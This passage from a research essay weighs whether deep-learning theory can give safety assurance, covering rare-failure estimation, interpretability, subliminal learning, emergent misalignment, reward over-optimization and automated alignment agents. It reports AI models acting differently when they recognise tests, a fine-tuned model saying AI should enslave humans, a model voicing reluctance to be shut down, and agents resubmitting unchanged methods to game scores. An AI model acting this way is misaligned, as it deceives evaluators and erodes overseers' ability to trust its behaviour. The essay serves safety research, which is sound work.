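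- an account of why the finished model behaves as it does, such as why it approved one suspicious transfer and blocked a similar one
- assurance about situations nobody has tested, such as confidence that no message from a stranger will make it empty a customer's account

The forecast is difficult because many rules fit the same examples. The model could learn to refuse to help thieves, to refuse any message containing the word "steal", or to refuse when someone seems to be checking. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, so they control what the model learns only indirectly. In the interview with Imbue, the theorist Daniel Kunin contrasts this with civil engineering, where an engineer designs the bridge itself, whereas a developer designs a process that produces the model.

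### A failure once in ten million queries

Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million queries. A developer who tries 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If each failure adds 10 to the loss on that query, the average loss rises by 0.000001, which nobody would notice on a training curve. But if the model answers a billion queries a day, it fails about 100 times daily.

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer needs about 30 million tests without a failure, and someone has to check every answer. Even then, the result holds only for queries like those tested. If a trick that triggers the failure spreads online until one query in 10,000 uses it, there will be 100,000 failures a day.

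A good theory of averages would be enough for small harms, such as rude replies, where the average matters, but not for cases where a single failure could help someone make a biological weapon.

Simon and colleagues say that the theories they review emphasize accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. In physics, a theory of averages can also cover rare events. The chance that 100 gas molecules will all be in the left half of a box is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Physicists can calculate this without seeing it happen because the molecules move almost independently and nobody is pushing them to the left. Neither condition holds for a neural network, because its neurons depend heavily on one another and some users deliberately search for inputs that make it fail.

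Safety engineers work with similar numbers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a thousand trucks driving day and night. Aircraft engineers avoid such tests by calculating the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has two independent control systems and each fails on one flight in 10,000, both should fail on only one flight in 100 million. The Georgetown research center CSET points out that control theory helped engineers guarantee very low failure rates for aircraft and cars, and that machine learning has no equivalent.

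### Estimating what is too rare to see

Some researchers are trying to measure rare failures with fewer tests. Some failures are rare because a model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

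To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the difference. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each such answer. In 500 samples, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures, a rate of one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The estimate will probably be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harm that the original can produce. Harmless rewording of a request also changed the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

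*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful output, then tracked how the highest probability rose with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful output once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 should produce a harmful output about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. This pattern has some mathematical support from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples.

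Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. This is a useful mid-level theory of one part of the problem. But the tests covered only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and a billion requests is about 11,000 times 90,000. The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble past ones, which attackers have strong reason to prevent.

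A more ambitious approach is to estimate the risk of a failure from the network's internal activity, without finding any input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that developers could then train a model to lower the estimate. The usual method, adversarial training, works only on failures that someone has already found. But in their experiments with small transformers, searching for inputs that trigger the failure gave better estimates than extrapolating from internal activity.

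Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the extrapolation with a step-by-step search. Their program starts with many typical patterns of internal activity, keeps those closest to causing the failure, generates similar ones, and repeats. If half the patterns survive each round and reaching the failure takes 30 rounds, the probability is about one in 2³⁰, or one in a billion. The program gets its patterns from a statistical model of the network's activity, so any error in that model carries over to the estimate. They tested the method on networks with at most four layers and defined a "failure" as producing one particular token, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a failure such as deceiving a customer.

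### Is theory necessary for safety?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building AI smarter than people is reckless without a mature understanding of how it works. They compare the field to alchemy. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but a failure with such a system might kill everyone who could learn from it. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to cause such a disaster, and those may behave differently from a system capable of causing one.

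This argument assumes that the first serious failure would be irreversible and that safe behavior in weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Developers who increase a model's abilities in small steps, with tests at each step, can hope that the second assumption is false. But they would need a reason to think the steps are small enough for safe behavior at one step to be good evidence about the next, and none of the theories so far provides one. If both assumptions are right, a partial theory of training loss would not make building such a system much less reckless.

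The machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin also considers theory a prerequisite for managing the risks of AI, but he asks for a more modest kind. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes him as saying that by theory he means finding precise measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do, rather than proving theorems. By this standard, the scaling laws are already a start. Belkin finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complex systems without understanding their principles. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that control is impossible without theory, since people have managed many things they didn't understand.

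Medicine has often relied on treatments before anyone knew why they worked. *Intellectual Debt*, whose title is its name for this practice, mentions that aspirin took a century to explain. Doctors could meanwhile see that it relieved pain, but researchers didn't connect it with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980, after some eighty years of use. They found the connection by comparing sick children with healthy ones, not from a theory of aspirin. Doctors then stopped giving it to most children, and the illness nearly disappeared in the United States. Testing and experience were eventually enough, but only because the harm from each case was limited and doctors could change course.

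In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland uses steam engines to argue the opposite, that engineers needed science to prevent disasters. This is true, but the general theory wasn't what they needed most. Physicists had worked out thermodynamics by the 1850s, yet boilers kept exploding for decades. Inspections and better materials did much to stop this, along with a simple formula for the stress in a boiler's wall:

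stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A boiler with a radius of 50 centimeters and walls 1 centimeter thick has a stress of about 50 megapascals in its walls at ten atmospheres. Steel breaks at roughly 400 megapascals, so the boiler has a wide safety margin, and an engineer can calculate this without bursting the boiler.

A formula like this for AI would be a partial theory that gives real assurance. It would need a quantity that shows how close a model is to doing harm and that changes smoothly enough for a safety margin to be reliable. The closest measure so far may be the highest risk among past requests, which Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring while a model is in use. Unlike stress, this risk can jump without warning when users start making a new kind of request.

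People who favor testing and engineering can also point out that theory contributed little to making models capable, so there is no obvious reason to think safety requires it. But developers can notice missing abilities more easily than some safety failures. A model that can't do arithmetic gets a low score on an arithmetic test, and they can keep making changes until the score improves. If a model fails once in ten million queries, or behaves well only during tests, there may be no low score to improve.

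### Full understanding or useful tools?

Mechanistic interpretability most directly tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that developers can't reliably predict harmful behavior or rule it out because they can't see how models work. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Such a scan would be very valuable, but it could still miss some problems. If a model has 20 problems and the scan has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one.

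In late 2025, leading researchers disagreed publicly about how much understanding to aim for. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioral tests to finding a bug by having a program print a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if its designers know why it works, and that otherwise they can't tell when it will stop working.

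Gao thinks researchers can measure their progress toward this goal. One test is to replace the activity of everything except the parts of a network that supposedly explain a behavior with its average, and see whether the behavior survives. A 2022 explanation of how a model does one simple language task needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. For tasks of similar difficulty, Gao's group has found explanations with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it trained new models with very few connections to get them, so the results don't explain existing models. Gao acknowledges that every current method scores zero under the strictest measures he knows of.

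A commenter objected, as Hendrycks and Hiscott did, that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts wouldn't solve this, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked what would follow if researchers could explain a model on each small region of its possible inputs but never as a whole. Ecologists and economists are in roughly that position. The safety risk would be in the regions that nobody had thought to examine.

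In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's features, and had improved them on technical measures. It had expected classifiers built on those features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

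Their main example is a test by Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior, apparently because it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers used a simple method based on one pair of prompts to weaken the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind rightly concludes that partial understanding was enough to be useful, but also warns that it is hard to tell whether such a change reveals the model's normal behavior or has side effects of its own. The example also weakens the case for purely statistical assurance, because thirty million successful tests prove little if the model can distinguish them from real use.

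The pragmatic approach combines imperfect methods. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called for a portfolio of techniques that each add some confidence. How much confidence they add together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 queries, and a monitor misses one harmful act in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a harmful act gets through once in ten million queries. If the monitor tends to fail on the same queries as the model and misses half of the harmful acts, one gets through every 20,000 queries. Using different methods doesn't guarantee independence, as the shared failures in the Fragile Families Challenge showed. A theory that predicted when two networks fail on the same inputs would therefore help a great deal, even if it explained little else.

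Simon and colleagues suggest that a partial theory could also test the assumptions behind interpretability. Researchers often assume, for example, that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity. Anthropic's correction for test awareness works best if that is true. If a concept has several directions or a curved shape, removing one direction leaves part of the concept behind. Learning mechanics might explain when training produces simple directions.

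Lawrence Chan objects in *Quick paper review* that learning mechanics offers no hope of a rigorous tool for auditing models. He is probably right that it can't do the audit, but it could still show what an audit can detect. For example, a doctor can't use the theory of optics to diagnose influenza, but the theory does show that an ordinary light microscope can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometers. Influenza viruses are about 100 nanometers across, so a doctor who sees none under the microscope can't conclude that there are none. Interpretability researchers who look for deception and find none don't have a comparable limit for what their tools can detect.

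### Two lessons from older fields

Lucas warned that an economic regularity may disappear once a government relies on it, and a safety test can similarly stop working once developers train models against it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive and a detector catches 95 of them. If the developer discards those 95, 5 deceptive models remain. If the developer instead trains the 95 until the detector no longer flags them, some may become honest and others may only get better at hiding their deception. If half of the 95 are still deceptive, about 50 deceptive models remain in total, and the detector can't find any of them. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions. Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

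The lesson doesn't apply to every regularity in deep learning. Developers have used scaling laws to plan training runs for years, and this hasn't made the laws fail, because training doesn't reward a model for departing from the predicted loss. A measurement is therefore more likely to stay reliable if developers keep it out of training, although a model can still act differently when it recognizes that it is being measured.

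Economists had their clearest successes in auctions and matching markets, where they could write the rules to fit the theory. Developers can also write the rules a model operates under. The bank could put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the accounts to block transfers of more than $500 per customer per day. No customer could then lose more than $500 a day through the model, whatever it does, and the bank needs no theory of deep learning to be sure of this.

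*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 post, recommends simple restrictions of this kind, partly because of experience in ecology. Ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. The post argues that the only efficient way to find out exactly what a complex AI system will do is to run it, and that simpler models can reliably predict only a few things. A commenter replied that those few things may be the important ones. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

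Gao's group applies the same lesson inside the network by building sparse models with the simplicity that interpretability methods require. Google DeepMind sees no sign that this approach will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Restrictions on what a model can do take fewer resources, but they work only for harms that a programmer can define. For example, code can limit a transfer to $500 but can't recognize all bad financial advice. Restrictions also make a model less useful, and they fail if it finds a way around them. Auction designers face a milder version of this problem, because bidders also look for loopholes but are no smarter than the designers.

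## What has partial theory done for alignment so far?

The theorists' clearest practical success, μP, makes large models cheaper to train but doesn't make them safer. Researchers have also applied partial theories to alignment, with mixed results. In several cases, they observed surprising behavior first and developed the theory to explain it afterward.

### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue number sequences. Then they trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers alone. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that such students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose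 teacher had no favorite. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Cloud and colleagues published a theorem along with these experiments. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step toward some goal. If the student then takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, it can't move away from the teacher's goal and will usually move toward it.

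A network with just two weights, u and v, can show why. Say its owl preference is u + v, its number output is 2u − v, and both weights start at 1 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to have a stronger owl preference raises both its weights to 1.1, which also moves its number output from 1 to 1.1. The student trains only to output 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on the squared error moves the student's u to 1.04 and v to 0.98. Its owl preference rises from 2 to 2.02, although it never trained on owls.

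Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's first step as

student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

where Δ is the teacher's movement and J is the table of slopes of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights. The overlap between the two movements is proportional to |JΔ|², and a square is never negative.

The argument fails when the starting weights differ. A student that starts at u = 1.5 and v = 0.5 has the same initial preference for owls as the other student, but its number output is 2.5. Training it toward 1.1 moves the weights to u = 0.94 and v = 0.78, which lowers its preference for owls to 1.72. Most of this change corrects for the difference in starting weights, which has nothing to do with owls.

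Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this on handwritten digits. They gave a small network extra outputs that had no role in recognizing digits. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
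| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, but only the extra output layer could change | 8.37% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The third row shows that the knowledge passes through the layers that both kinds of output share.

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. In a similar experiment, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that on 78% of steps, the update that made the student imitate the teacher also pointed toward better digit recognition. The two directions were nearly perpendicular on average, but the small bias added up to 55% accuracy. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens when the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point.

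Li and colleagues explain all this with a version of the neural tangent kernel that measures how training on one kind of output changes another. They also use it to explain why random noise transfers more than real images do. This is a good use of the kernel, but other researchers had already reported the facts it explains.

The theorem fits language models less well. In the owl experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. They could largely predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer by adding each animal's vector to an untrained student. The four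 preferences whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. They also found that training with Adam passed on the preferences, but training with plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did not.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further limits on the effect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the open models they studied, transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud's group had found the effect most reliably,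 because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The theorem therefore correctly explains why shared starting weights matter, but it can't predict which traits will spread in a particular language model. The practical advice is to avoid training a model on the outputs of another model that shares its starting weights and may have unwanted traits, even if those outputs have been carefully filtered. A developer could arrive at the same advice from the experiments alone.

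### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a bigger surprise in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security.

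No theory predicted this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the researchers found it by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of a list of possible results would be. Those researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. In principle, someone could have used the neural tangent kernel to anticipate the effect, since it estimates how much training on one input changes the answer to another. But they would first have had to suspect a connection between insecure code and questions about humanity.

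Two groups soon proposed explanations. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that they linked to a "misaligned persona", and showed that strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's behavior. Anthropic researchers found similar "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told to be kind. On this account, a model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning changes which one it imitates.

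A simple calculation shows how narrow evidence could have a broad effect. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to slip a security hole into code. After three examples, the odds are even. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the odds wouldn't change. This matches the result with the security class, though a network needn't actually do this calculation.

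Another group argues that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In their experiments, the general solution reached a given loss with a smaller change in the weights, and random disturbances damaged it less. Tolerance to disturbance is close to what the learning coefficient measures, so singular learning theory might eventually explain why training favors the general solution.

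These accounts are plausible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still unclear why narrow training generalizes so broadly. Research groups use different models and training methods, so their explanations are hard to test against one another. Even the size of the effect is uncertain, because different graders can give the same answers quite different scores. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* adds that the explanations depend too heavily on subjectively defined changes to a model's internal activity.

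A better test of an explanation is whether it leads to predictions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This is useful for guessing where a known problem will be worst, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the problem itself.

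The persona account has no equations, but it is one of the few explanations of how models generalize that have changed how a company trains them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and that this wider misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompts said cheating was acceptable in that exercise. The company said it had started using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

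### Reward over-optimization

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Measuring this required far more human judgments than Gao, Schulman and Hilton could afford, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to choose answers.

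In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which says how far the chosen answers differ statistically from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the true score followed

R = d · (α − β · d)

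where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. These are the results if α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, a similar formula with β · ln d in place of β · d fitted better.

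Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still held. Although the formula was only an empirical regularity, it passed a test of prediction.

The simplest available theory made worse predictions. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of score should bring half a point of quality. More effort spent selecting for high scores would then bring smaller and smaller gains, but would never make the answers worse. Quality did fall in the experiments, so either the noise was of another kind or the optimization was finding errors that this theory leaves out.

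Later work extended the formula and partly explained it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the overall pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the improvement from a simplified model:

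gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in their quality. The square root appears because the best of n random draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest.

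If p is 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the data limit by only about 27%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in true score. The derivation explains why the gains slow down and why more data allows more optimization, but the limit doesn't determine how steeply quality falls once a developer has optimized too far.

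*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also shows theoretically that correctly ranking the very best answers matters most for a reward model. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons between excellent answers instead of between good and bad ones.

Developers were already limiting KL divergence before 2022, so the idea didn't come from the formula. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which finds the same problem in robots that plan with learned rewards, lists other remedies, including averaging several reward models. The formula is hard to use for setting an exact limit because α and β depend on the true score, which Gao and colleagues could measure only because they used a model in place of people.

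### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how this can arise in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer neurons than features, then reconstruct the list. With two neurons and five features that were rarely present together, the network represented the features as five directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

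The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, their readings are 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same steps then leave only feature 2, which is absent, and remove the two that are present. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare, and the toy networks did stop using it when features were present too often.

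The theory suggested a way to reverse the process. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild a model's activity x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of direction i, and λ sets the penalty for using many directions. In 2023 two groups showed that this gives far more interpretable features than single neurons do. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers turned up one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

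Here theory came first and led to a tool, but the tool had weaknesses. OpenAI reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowered performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. The overlap should have been much larger if the features were simply the parts the model is made of.

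In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, a step toward its later pragmatic program. Its classifiers built on autoencoder features had performed worse than a simpler one that used the model's raw activity. The team still saw some use for the method, because an autoencoder can turn up something nobody thought to label, whereas a simple classifier needs labeled examples of what it is looking for.

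In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and sparse autoencoders helped some of them. The team that could only talk to the model failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders added.

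### Tracing behavior back to data

If a model does something strange, its developers would like to know which training examples are responsible. Removing each one and retraining would take far too long. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of adding one example to n others:

change in output ≈ −(1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss on the example, and H is the table of curvatures of the average loss. Suppose a model predicts a household's average electricity use, which was 20 kilowatt-hours a day over 100 days. If we add another day with a use of 50, the formula gives an increase in the prediction of 30/100, or 0.3. The true increase is 0.297.

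The formula is less accurate for deep networks because their loss isn't shaped like a simple bowl. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that it often fails to predict the effect of retraining a network without a given example. It better predicts the effect of training the finished network a little further with that example counting for less. A 2023 method called TRAK treats the finished network as linear in its weights, as the neural tangent kernel does, which makes the calculation manageable for larger models.

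In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. When one model wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential training texts included science fiction about AI systems that try to survive. The finding is informative, but nobody could check it by retraining such a large model without those texts.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, ran a more direct test in November. They trained models to continue lists with completely random numbers, so there was no owl-loving teacher. They estimated how much each number in the data pushed the model toward naming a chosen animal as its favorite. Then they trained a new model on the same lists, ignoring the numbers that pushed the wrong way, and its stated favorite changed. The estimates came before the result,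 as the test of prediction requires. But Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works, and the best numbers to ignore varied even between training runs with the same recipe.

Proponents of singular learning theory want to go further and design data to produce a chosen kind of generalization. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made the case in *You Are What You Eat* in 2025, and *Patterning* gave a method a year later. The method uses susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. Suppose giving 1% more weight to computer code strengthens structure A by 2 units and structure B by 1, and giving 1% more weight to stories strengthens A by 1 and B by 3. To strengthen A by 5 units and leave B unchanged, a developer would give code 3% more weight and stories 1% less.

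The researchers used this approach to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. They also tested it on a small network that had to judge whether brackets balance, where more than one algorithm fitted the training data perfectly. By changing the data, they could choose which algorithm the network learned. Alignment needs this kind of control, because a model that refuses harmful requests in training may also have learned any of several rules. But the calculation assumes small changes and a Bayesian learner, and someone must first identify the structures to aim for, when nobody knows which structure in a language model corresponds to honesty.

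### Estimating behavior from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to calculate what a network does on average without running it on many inputs. Its researchers start with an estimate that treats quantities as independent by default, then correct it as they find reasons to think the quantities are related.

Take a layer of 100 neurons, each of which outputs max(0, z), where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. Each neuron's output averages about 0.4, so the total averages about 40. If the neurons are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.8. Suppose the network does something dangerous when the total exceeds 75. That is six standard deviations above the average, and treating the total as a bell curve gives a probability of about one in a billion, so testing a few million inputs would almost certainly miss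 it.

But if each pair of neurons has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 19 and the probability to about 3%. The difficulty is therefore finding the dependencies that matter, and a trained network has many of them.

In January 2026 the center published a set of tiny trained networks as a challenge. One has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95% accuracy. The center's researchers could not yet explain it well enough to calculate its accuracy efficiently from the weights. The program is the most ambitious attempt to provide the assurance that testing can't, but it has not yet produced anything developers can use.

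### Ten failures reduced by trial and error

A team at Anthropic got much quicker results with very little theory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to fix in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The problems included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose and test training methods, and share their results. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

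The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their progress on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on each of three benchmarks would get 50%, while one that closed 90% of the gap on two but made no progress on the third would get zero. The evaluator rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

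For all ten problems, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

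The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score among 150 equally good methods would be about 5 points too high. The same selection effect occurs in best-of-n sampling. The agents also exploited it deliberately. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

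The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Theory played a small part even here. Nearly all the methods for reducing power seeking used preference optimization, mostly a technique called DPO. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the exact formula for the best model under a KL penalty. The derivation concerns the goal of training, not how networks learn. None of the agents needed the neural tangent kernel or a learning coefficient.

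The result is strong evidence that developers can reduce a failure without understanding it, provided they know how to measure it. Much of the success depended on people having built several good benchmarks for each problem, because optimizing a single one did not generalize. Emergent misalignment had no benchmark before Betley's group discovered the phenomenon by accident.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out another danger. Much alignment research, such as judging whether a safety argument holds, has no clear score. Agents doing this work could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They suggest developing methods that estimate very rare failures accurately enough for agents to reduce them. The agents would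 then have a score to improve even when ordinary tests show no failures.
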